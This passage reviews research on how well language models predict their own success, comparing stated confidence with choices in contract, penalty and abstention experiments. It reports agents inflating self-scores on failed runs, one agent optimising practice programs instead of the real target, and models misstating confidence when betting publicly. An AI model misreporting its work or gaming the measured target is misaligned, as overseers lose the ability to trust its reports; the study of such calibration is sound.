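The gaps reported so far come mostly from verbal measures, which use the number or words a model gives when asked how confident it is. With a behavioural measure, researchers infer confidence from what the model chooses when failure carries a penalty. The two measures can disagree. For example, a builder may say there is a 90% chance of finishing by June and still refuse a contract with a penalty for finishing late.

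Barkan and colleagues took both measures at once by casting each model as a software contractor.

### The contract experiment

In each session, a model receives nine offers, one at a time, to write a Python function from BigCodeBench for hypothetical money. For each offer, it states its likelihood of success and then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns the result, earning $1 if the code passes every test and losing $1 if any test fails. Declining costs nothing. The model can see all earlier offers, decisions, code and results, along with its running profit.

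Half the tasks came from those that all the earlier models had solved, and half from those that all of them had failed. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were added later, Barkan and colleagues replaced the tasks that didn't fit this pattern. Each of the nine offers could be solvable or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences, and the experiment used all of them. So exactly half the offers at each position were solvable, and earlier results gave no clue about whether the next task was solvable.

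If a model's chance of solving a task is p, accepting the contract brings

expected profit = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average profit, accepts whenever p is above 0.5. On average, a contract with a 70% chance of success earns 40 cents, and one with a 40% chance loses 20 cents. Accepting every offer and declining every offer both yield an average profit of zero. A model that knew which contracts it could solve would accept only that half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 a session.

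Between these extremes, profit depends on S, the share of solvable tasks the model accepts, and F, the share of unsolvable ones:

profit per offer = (S − F) / 2

Declining offers at random lowers S and F together and earns nothing. A model gains from caution only if it declines a larger share of the tasks it would fail than of the tasks it would solve.

The instructions strongly encourage caution. They give profit as the goal, but they also tell the model that some contracts are very challenging, that it should decline any it isn't confident about, and that failing a contract it accepted is a sign of overconfidence. Any remaining overconfidence therefore occurs despite an explicit warning. A model that grows more cautious may only be following the instructions, and Barkan and colleagues ran no version without the warning for comparison.

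### What the models learned from failing

Every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50% on both the first contract and the ninth. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or how often it accepted contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and remained highly overconfident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose.

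The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model. Most models' AUROC improved slightly over the session, but Sonnet 3.5's did not, and several smaller models got worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

A model's profits can rise even if it gets no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, because a model that accepts every task isn't using the ability it already has. Suppose a model gives its solvable tasks estimates of 95%, 90% and 85% in equal numbers, and its unsolvable ones 90%, 85% and 80%. If it accepts anything above 50%, it accepts every offer and earns nothing. If it accepts only at 90% or more, it takes two-thirds of the solvable tasks and one-third of the unsolvable ones, and earns about 17 cents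 per offer. Its estimates are the same in both cases, with an average of 87.5% and an AUROC of 0.78.

Eight results are not much to learn from. A forecaster who started out expecting 80% success, with as much confidence as ten earlier tasks would justify, should still expect 67% after four successes and four failures. The stronger models had some reason to start high, since they solve well over half of BigCodeBench, and Barkan and colleagues didn't tell them that the success rate had been set at 50%. An average estimate above 50% on the ninth contract therefore doesn't prove that the models failed to learn. GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed, however, which is much harder to justify.

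The record can also make a selective model look better than it is, because the model never finds out whether it would have solved the tasks it declined. Once the model in the example had raised its threshold to 90%, two-thirds of its submissions would pass. It could reasonably conclude that it was good at these contracts in general, although it could solve only half of them. Outside coding, *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that experience alone had a small effect. Replaying 50 scored answers lowered the average calibration error of four models only from 0.311 to 0.279.

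The choice of tasks probably made the contracts easier to sort than ordinary work would be, because a model could in principle earn the full 50 cents by judging how hard each task was in general, without knowing its own strengths.

Barkan and colleagues again switched off hidden reasoning, but this time they told the models, asking them to estimate their chance of success in a single generation with no chain of thought. This removes one doubt about their simpler experiment on the same benchmark. However, the instructions called for careful thinking, and the models had nowhere to do it because the reply had to consist of a percentage and a decision. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with longer tasks, where reasoning could stay on.

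They also think poor self-knowledge limits some risks for now, because an agent that misjudges its chances at a cyberattack, for example, is more likely to fail and be detected. But they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

### Recovering preferences from the decisions

Barkan and colleagues next asked whether each model's decisions made sense given the numbers it had stated. They grouped the offers by the model's wealth w, its net profit at the time, which could range from −$8 to $8. For each w, they found the threshold p_T(w) that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. For every model, nearly all decisions fitted these thresholds.

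A rational agent whose estimate falls exactly on its threshold doesn't mind whether it accepts or declines. If u(w) is its utility, or how much it values having w dollars, then

p_T(w) × u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T(w)) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The scale of utility is arbitrary, so Barkan and colleagues set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and calculated the other values outwards from there, a dollar at a time. For a model with a threshold of 80% at zero wealth, the equation gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. Losing a dollar therefore lowers this model's utility four times as much as gaining a dollar raises it.

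They calculated risk aversion from the curve as −u″(w)/u′(w), a standard measure in economics of how quickly extra money loses its value. It was positive for every model at every level of wealth. For most models it was roughly constant at wealth levels of −$2 and above, and lower at levels below −$2. This is a weak version of a pattern in people, who tend to take more risks when they are behind.

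The analysis tests less than it seems to. The equation can be rearranged as

[u(w + 1) − u(w)] / [u(w) − u(w − 1)] = (1 − p_T(w)) / p_T(w)

For any threshold between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is positive, so every extra dollar adds some utility. The method therefore produces a utility function that rises with wealth from almost any set of thresholds, although Barkan and colleagues treat such a function as one of two signs of rationality. The right-hand side is below 1 whenever the threshold is above 50%, so positive risk aversion means only that the models required a stated chance of success above 50% before accepting.

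Keeping to a threshold, the other sign of rationality, is an informative test, but it is easy to pass for a model that rarely declines. If a model accepts 95% of offers, a threshold of zero will match 95% of its decisions, whatever estimates it gives. The test is much harder for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which turns down half its offers. There is almost no data for fitting a threshold at the extremes of wealth, since only two of the 512 sequences open with eight unsolvable tasks.

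The format also favoured consistency, because the model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply. A model may decline partly because it has just written "60%". Requesting the two separately would have been a stricter test.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but that the estimates were wrong. For example, if a model estimates an 85% chance of solving a task when its real chance is 50%, accepting the task can still be sensible based on that estimate. However, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that six models failed to act rationally on non-coding questions, even when the prompt spelled out the penalties.

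### Two verdicts on the same model

By the end of its sessions, Sonnet 3.5 was highly overconfident by the verbal measure but about right by the behavioural one, since it accepted half the offers and could solve half. GPT-4.1 looked overconfident on both measures.

Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. Sonnet 3.5 overestimated its chance of success but also required too high a chance before accepting a contract, and the two errors roughly cancelled. If that is correct, fixing only the estimates would make such a model decline too many contracts. With a threshold of 80%, it would turn down contracts it had a 70% chance of completing, even though each would earn 40 cents on average.

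An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* credited the improved profits to models "increasing their risk aversion" during the session. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the utility analysis, which gives each model one fixed curve for all nine contracts. If a model becomes more risk-averse with experience, sorting its decisions by wealth mixes early ones with late ones, and a change over time can look like a response to being ahead or behind.

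A high threshold has at least two other possible explanations. The model may be following the instruction to decline when it isn't confident. Or it may have learned to discount its own estimates. If it fails half the tasks it rates at an 85% chance of success, it should accept only tasks it rates higher, even if it is risk-neutral. The contract data can't separate these explanations, because each predicts the same choices.

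Taken literally, though, strong risk aversion over single dollars has absurd implications. If a model's threshold were 80% at every level of wealth, each dollar would be worth a quarter of the one before. If the next dollar it gained were worth 1 unit of utility, all the dollars it could ever gain would be worth about 1.33 units in total, while losing one dollar would take away 4. It would therefore refuse an even chance of winning a million dollars or losing one dollar. The same is true for any constant threshold above two-thirds.

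### Gambles with known odds

Researchers can measure a model's attitude to risk separately from its judgment of its own ability by telling it the odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, and found the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. A risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5 on their scale. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 and GPT-5.1 at 9.29.

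These figures translate loosely into contract thresholds. If GPT-4.1 turned down a sure 7.57 tokens, it would be risking them for an even chance of gaining another 12.43. If it weighed dollars lost against dollars gained in the same proportion, it would accept a contract with a 62% or higher chance of success. GPT-5.1 would accept at 54%. Both thresholds show some caution, but far less than a threshold of 80% or 90% would.

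Larger sums made some models moderately more careful. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid a gamble worth $10 and about 15% to avoid one worth $10 million.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the contract experiment, was mildly cautious in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). It took 84% of the gambles that were better than the sure option and 11% of those that were worse. When the gamble and the sure option were equal in value, it gambled 32% of the time.

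Other studies disagree on whether models avoid risk or seek it. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 play 30 sessions of 90 choices and fitted a model of its preferences. GPT-4.1 gave losses slightly less weight than gains, so it would accept a contract that wins or loses $1 even if its chance of success were just under 50%. In the betting task of *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini were more risk averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek sought risk.

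A fixed dislike of risk therefore seems unlikely to explain why the Claude models in particular are cautious. Their high thresholds are more likely due in part to the instructions, or to some allowance for their own inflated estimates. However, none of these gambling studies used the contract prompt, and a model may treat a bet on its own code differently from a bet on a coin flip.

### Bids for repository work

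BigCodeBench functions are short. The nearest test with money on full repositories is by Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, who asked six models for advance estimates on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench issues. The models didn't choose whether to take the work. Fradkin and Krishnan turned each estimate into the lowest price at which the job would break even, with a $2 penalty for failure:

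bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

They then drew a price at random between $0 and $1, and the model won the job if its bid was at or below that price. If token costs are ignored, an estimate of 90% gives a bid of 22 cents, and an estimate of two-thirds gives a bid of $1. Any lower estimate gives a bid above $1, which cannot win.

| Model | Mean estimate | Success rate | Gap in points | Auctions won |
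|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | +12 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | −4 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 77% | −2 | 29% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66% | 80% | −13 | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 75% | −14 | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | −17 | 5% |

Five of the six models underestimated themselves, which is direct evidence against the claim that advance estimates on coding tasks are always too high. The three GPT models missed by too much for sampling error to be a likely explanation. The models solved most of these tasks, so the hard-easy effect may account for some of the underestimation.

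The tools may also explain some of the gap between estimates and success rates. The models could run tests and revise their work in the runs used to measure success, but the prompt for an estimate referred only to "one attempt". On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 (74%) in that setup but only 24 (48%) when each attempt was a single patch with no test feedback, even with a second try. Its average estimate was 63%, between the two rates.

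GPT-5.2 was so underconfident that it hardly ever won a job, and it earned 0.6 cents per task. It could have earned 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it would solve. Fradkin and Krishnan report that the overconfident Gemini 3 Pro made the largest profit, 30 cents per task. That figure is hard to reconcile with the penalty for failure. Gemini failed 18 of the 93 tasks, and if it won those jobs at its usual rate, the penalties alone would have cost it about 33 cents per task.

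Fradkin and Krishnan also tried giving each model a summary of its success rate on the other tasks, its average estimate and the difference between them. The average estimate across the six models rose from 73% to 81%, compared with a success rate of 79%, and the calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. The models in the contract experiment had to work out their own bias from a handful of raw results, which may be why they corrected it less. Average profit in the auctions didn't improve (8.5 cents per task before, 8.2 after), which Fradkin and Krishnan attribute to the models' limited ability to predict which tasks they would solve.

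## Whether the stated number is the belief that guides the model's choices

By the end of the contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5's stated estimates were still far too high, but it was accepting about the right share of contracts. Such a mismatch has two possible interpretations. The stated number may be a usable report of the estimate a model acts on, in which case an agent that overstates its chances will also submit patches it should have held back. Or the model may produce the number separately from its choices, in which case overconfident statements would reveal little about how the agent behaves, and it could be more or less careful than they suggest.

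A model's choices follow the order of its stated estimates if it accepts the tasks it rates itself most likely to complete. They also follow the level of those estimates if its cut-off for accepting a task suits the stakes. Most of the experiments test only one of these.

### Raising the price of a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models' choices match the level of confidence they state. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. The models also stated their confidence.

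If c is the chance of being right, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average, so a model should answer only when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 0.1, answering is justified at 9% confidence or above. That threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 91% with a penalty of 10, and 99% with a penalty of 100.

The models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't make a question harder. But they also kept answering almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

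The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. The scores are average points divided by 1 + λ. The last column shows what each model would have scored if the researchers had applied the rule above to its stated confidence.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Choices that fit the rule | Score from own choices | Score from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
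| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' stated confidence is often useful but that the models don't use it. These scores are weak evidence that it is useful. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, and none of the ten models reached 0 even with the rule. Most of the improvement could therefore come from answering fewer questions, regardless of which ones. The stated confidence was also too high for the rule to prevent negative scores.

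Some of the mismatches are small. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence was about 6 points below the level needed to justify answering, on average, which may reflect little more than a habit of giving 90% or 95%. GPT-5-nano's shortfall was 37 points. It took much more risk than its stated confidence justified, answering questions that it rated at about even odds when the penalty for a mistake was at least ten times the reward for a correct answer.

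A newer model showed a similar mismatch between its stated confidence and its choices on multiple-choice questions about court rulings. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna picked an answer on 60% of the items that had no correct option, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Discarding its answers below 90% confidence removed many of the errors, so the stated confidence carried information that the model's choices did not reflect. Finding the right cut-off required questions with known answers.

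### Telling the model where to draw the line

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured confidence mainly from token probabilities. A model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. When the options are numbered, the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" show how strongly the model favours each one. The researchers used a separate set of questions to rescale these probabilities and bring them closer to the model's success rates.

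GPT-4o first answered every question and got 63.7% right. The researchers then let it abstain and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, and it abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it abstained on, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. In another round, they told it to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, and it abstained more as they raised the threshold.

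The choices to answer or abstain tracked confidence much more closely than correctness. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer. Its first-round score implies that it would also have been right on about 60% of those it declined, if its answers had stayed the same. It also didn't apply the thresholds literally. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

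The causal evidence comes from Gemma, whose activations (the internal values a network computes as it processes text) the researchers could change. Shifting the activations in a "low confidence" direction raised the abstention rate from 28.2% to 66.5%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 7.0%. But the researchers had defined this direction by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the option to abstain. The direction therefore partly represents abstaining itself, so some effect on abstention was to be expected. The experiment is good evidence that an internal signal controls the choice, but weaker evidence that the signal is a belief about being right.

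Wording may account for part of the disagreement between the two studies. In one study, Gemma barely reacted to the thresholds in the original prompt, and the researchers had to choose a better prompt from 20 paraphrases. In the other, Wang and colleagues tried two prompts and left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty.

Capability probably matters too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models for probabilities and decisions about the same cases, which involved testing a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the result of a social-science experiment. They described the stakes as a probability threshold, as costs for different errors, or as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested, came closest to the correct threshold under all three descriptions. Weaker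 models often needed a higher probability before acting when the same decision was described as a bet.

For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all their other answers. This is the strongest evidence that models act on the probabilities they state. The result may not extend to models' predictions of their own success, since none of the questions were about that. The study also tested only thresholds from 5% to 33%, so it doesn't show whether Terra would hold back when the stakes required 91% or 99% confidence.

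### Readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence can predict its choices without being a good estimate of its success. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer quiz questions and state their confidence before they knew they would later have a choice about each answer. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. Four models answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and four with it, including Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

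Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, stated confidence predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

A difference like this could arise simply because a model applies a threshold to its number. If it commits whenever the number exceeds 70%, the number predicts the choice perfectly but correctness only imperfectly, even if it is well calibrated. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, what remained still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). So part of the stated number appears to reflect whether the model will commit to its answer, regardless of whether the answer is right. The evidence is weaker for the reasoning models,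 because the probability of one final token is a poor measure of uncertainty spread over a long chain of reasoning.

If the same is true of coding agents, a stated 90% is closer in meaning to "ready to submit" than to "nine in ten patches like this pass". That would fit the study by Kaddour and colleagues, in which patch reviewers gave high estimates to both working and failing patches. Overconfident statements would then also be a warning about behaviour, contrary to the view that they are only words. But an AUROC can't show whether a model that states 90% too often also commits too often.

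*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence comes from a signal formed before the model is asked for a rating. The study mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model formed the signal at the first token after its answer and retrieved it when asked for a rating. When the researchers copied the activations at that token from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Token probabilities did not fully explain the signal.

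A model's stated confidence doesn't always behave like a probability. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average totals ran from about 135% to 243% when the user had supplied the answers, and from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. Stated confidence can also change when others will see it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the mismatch between models' private reasoning and their stated confidence was largest when they bet publicly on winning, and some wrote that they were betting strategically.

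### What token probabilities and activations add

If a model's stated number leaves out information the model has about its chances, other measurements should recover it. On multiple-choice questions, they recover a little. In the models Kumaran tested without reasoning, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. With reasoning on, stated confidence did better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons.

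A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict an outcome from a model's activations. Kumaran's probe used Gemma 4's activations from just after the answer. It predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The stated and token-based measures together predicted correctness about as well, so the probe found no additional information about correctness in the activations.

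A model can estimate its success in advance only from a signal that exists before it answers. When Kumaran moved the probe to the end of the question, the AUROC for correctness fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had more success at this stage in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained probes on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, to predict whether at least one of a model's five solutions would be correct.

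| Model | Problems solved | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 77% | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 77% | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 79% | 0.69 |

These figures are higher than the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for estimates models stated before attempting SWE-bench Pro problems, but they don't show that the models had knowledge they failed to state. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't ask the models to state a probability for the same problems. They also trained their probes on hundreds of labelled successes and failures, which a model answering a prompt doesn't have. And a classifier given only the words of each problem reached an AUROC as high as 0.86, so much of the signal may come from the type of problem.

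The probes did worst on the strongest model. On mathematics, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning from low to high increased its success from 87% to 92% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. With more reasoning, more of the outcome may depend on what happens after the model starts work. Activations also reflected how hard students had found a mathematics problem more clearly than how often the model would solve it. The terminal-task estimates that Suvarna and colleagues collected likewise reflected difficulty for humans more clearly than the models' own success.

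Token probabilities are harder to use for a patch than for a quiz answer, because a patch has no single answer token and many of its tokens reflect choices, such as a variable name, that don't affect whether it works.

### Self-knowledge inferred from choices alone

Some experiments study a model's confidence through its choices, without asking for a number. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a test. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The aim is to maximise the team's correct answers, so a model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should pass those on.

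Most of the recent models did so to some extent. Ackerman correlated each model's choice to answer or delegate with whether it had answered the question correctly in an earlier test, controlling for visible features such as topic and length. No model's correlation exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The correlation with uncertainty in the token probabilities reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so the choices again followed internal confidence more closely than correctness.

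Visible features of the questions often misled the models. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, even though they did better than average on those questions. Such features, combined with a model's guess about how many college-educated people would know the answer, often predicted delegation as accurately as the model's own earlier results did.

At least some models also made overconfident choices in the game, even when nobody asked them to state their confidence as a number. OpenAI's models nearly always answered themselves more often than they should have, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

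### From quiz questions to a repository

Nearly all of this evidence comes from quiz questions or other single decisions. The penalty experiment, the work on confidence and commitment, and the Delegate Game all used questions that a model can answer in one reply. LiveCodeBench involves code but doesn't require a model to work in a repository.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a longer task, in which GPT-OSS-20B moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated where the model "believed" it was from its activations, and which positions it preferred from its moves. Its moves fell short of the value of the best move under that belief by 0.467 when it had to act at once and by 0.268 after reasoning. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then moved that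 way. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning. The beliefs were also about the map rather than the chance of success.

The quiz findings would carry over to an agent editing a repository only if the agent had a real alternative to submitting, which most coding benchmarks don't offer. The signal that forms after a short answer would also have to form after a patch that spans several files and dozens of commands, and reflect the patch as a whole. A reviewer in a new session must form its own signal by reading the code. Advance estimates are made before there is an answer to evaluate, so the findings about confidence after an answer may not apply to them.

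Researchers could test whether an agent's stated probability matches its choices by copying its session just before it submits a patch. One copy would state the probability that the patch passes. The others would choose between submitting it, with a fixed penalty for failure, and paying an engineer to take over the task, with a different price for each copy. If an agent that states 80% pays only when the price is below a fifth of the penalty, its choices match the probability it stated, and not only its ranking of which patches are more likely to pass.

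## Whether newer and stronger models are still overconfident

Developers have since replaced the models tested in both main studies. Overconfidence may persist in every generation of language models, or it may fade as models improve. The three models Kaddour and colleagues tested were among the strongest available when the paper came out in February 2026, and all three were still far too confident.

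A newer model may appear less overconfident only because its test was easier. Claude Opus 4.5 was heavily overconfident on SWE-bench Pro but slightly underconfident in MarketBench, where it solved most of the tasks. The two tests also used different prompts and tools. To show that newer models predict their own success more accurately, researchers need to test them on tasks they fail about as often as older models failed theirs.

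### Self-scores for rebuilt programs

The best-known sign of a change comes from *AgentTime*, a study of how well agents keep track of time. In its preliminary experiments, four models also scored their own work on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write a new version from scratch by running the original and observing its behaviour, without internet access. The official score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes.

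| Model | When it scored itself | Official score | Error in self-score | Most it could overrate itself on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | End of the same turn | 60.5% | About 20 points too high | 39.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | End of the same turn | 65.1% | About 20 points too high | 34.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Follow-up turn | 82.0% | Consistently too high | 18.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | Follow-up turn | 96.8% | Usually more than 10 points too low | 3.2 points |

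The models made these estimates after writing their programs, so the estimates don't show what the models would have predicted before starting. A self-score of 86 means that the model expects its program to pass 86% of the tests, which is different from an 86% chance of success.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 often gave themselves about 80, even on runs that went badly, and their self-scores correlated little with their results. Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. Opus 5 underestimated its results on two runs, giving itself 86 on both when they scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

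Accurate self-ratings would have averaged about 97, so Opus 5 had almost no room to overrate itself on average. That limit explains why its average error could not be large and positive, but not why it was so far below zero. Opus 5 typically expected to fail at least four times as many tests as it did, so it was underconfident on this benchmark.

The change from overconfidence in Opus 4.8 to underconfidence in Opus 5 could come entirely from better programs, with both models habitually giving themselves good but imperfect scores. It therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 knew more about its own work than Opus 4.8 did. A model that gave itself 85 every time would overrate itself by 20 points with Opus 4.8's results and underrate itself by 12 with Opus 5's. This explanation doesn't fit Sol, which consistently overrated itself despite having only 18 points of room to do so, and gave scores in the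 mid-90s to some of its worst runs.

The questions differed as well. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had to print a score "estimated from your own sense of effort" before they stopped, which a model could read as asking how hard it had tried. Opus 5 and Sol were asked "How well did you do?" in a new turn after finishing the work. That question doesn't mention hidden tests, so a model might lower its score for untidy code that works. A model may also take a follow-up question as a sign that something went wrong. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 judged its wrong patches more harshly in a follow-up turn than in the response that contained them. Sol overrated itself despite getting the same question as Opus 5, so the wording doesn't stop every model from overrating itself, though it may affect some models more than others. Asking each model both questions about the same runs would show how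 much the choice of question matters.

On php-src, the source code of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol both recognised that their work had gone poorly, but still guessed scores of around 70%. The true scores were 7% and 14.5%. Each model expected only about a third as many test failures as it had, which is as large an underestimate as any in the terminal-task experiment by Suvarna and colleagues. This is a single case, but overconfidence matters most when a model fails badly, and Opus 5 was overconfident here even though its estimates are usually modest.

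### Harder work for the newest models

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, in which the newest models could overestimate or underestimate their success by a wide margin. It tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Eight of the tasks are in software engineering, such as making the MicroPython interpreter run faster. The others involve machine learning, scientific computing and physical design, but they also require agents to write and test code.

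Each task includes cases that the agent can test against, but the final score depends on hidden cases. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result. Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 54.6%.

After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the same model the task instructions and a log of the run, and asked it to forecast the score on the hidden cases. They used the 21 tasks where they could also score the work on the provided cases. In the prompt, they explained the difference between provided and hidden cases and asked the model to name the main risk, which should have lowered the forecasts if it had any effect.

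All 14 models forecast too high on average. The mean error was 21 points (95% interval 18 to 25), and model averages ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models also gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true score. The range contained the true score in only 55% of runs, and the true score was below the range in 44%. A well-calibrated forecaster with evenly placed ranges would see the true score fall below the range in 10% of runs.

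Opus 5.5, a successor to Opus 5, overestimated its scores on this benchmark by at least 13 points. Its average score was 41.6%, so it had room to overestimate, which Opus 5 lacked on ProgramBench because nearly everything worked there. Either Opus 5.5 makes less modest estimates than Opus 5, or Opus 5's estimates were modest only because of that benchmark. The php-src case makes the second explanation more likely.

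The models also forecast their scores on the provided cases, and on 14 tasks those forecasts were within 5 points of the actual scores, so an unfamiliar scoring scale doesn't explain the error. On the same 14 tasks, they expected to score 7 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, but they scored 20 points lower. In the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases and then scored zero on the hidden ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, sped up MicroPython's practice programs instead of the interpreter, and measured its progress only on those programs.

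In half of the runs, the agent noted that its work might not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the rest. Most agents had also estimated their own scores during the run, and those estimates were about 25 points too high, so the error did not come from using a separate reader to make the forecasts.

The models had some ability to rank their own attempts. Each model made eight attempts per task, and choosing the one with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. Kaddour and colleagues found that patch reviewers were much worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones, but those reviewers did not see a log of the work, which often contains test results.

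The average error of 21 points is probably larger than it would be on ordinary engineering work. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a frontier agent averaged two-thirds of the way to the best attainable score, and they kept only 26 of roughly 400 candidates. This filter favours tasks on which models do worse than expected. On two of the 21 tasks, the hidden cases come from machines or regions that the provided data doesn't cover, and the forecasts were about 50 points too high. Without those two, the average error would be about 18 points. The filter can explain why scores were low, but the models could see a log of their own low-scoring work and still forecast too high.

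### Whether weaker models overrate themselves more

The weakest models on OWE-Bench were not the most overconfident. Beam 1.0 had the second-lowest score, 3.3%, but the smallest error, perhaps because its logs made it clear that little had worked. Gemini 4 Argon had by far the largest error but ranked eighth of 14. Its logs would have been especially misleading, because it scored 35 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, compared with 10 to 22 points for the other models.

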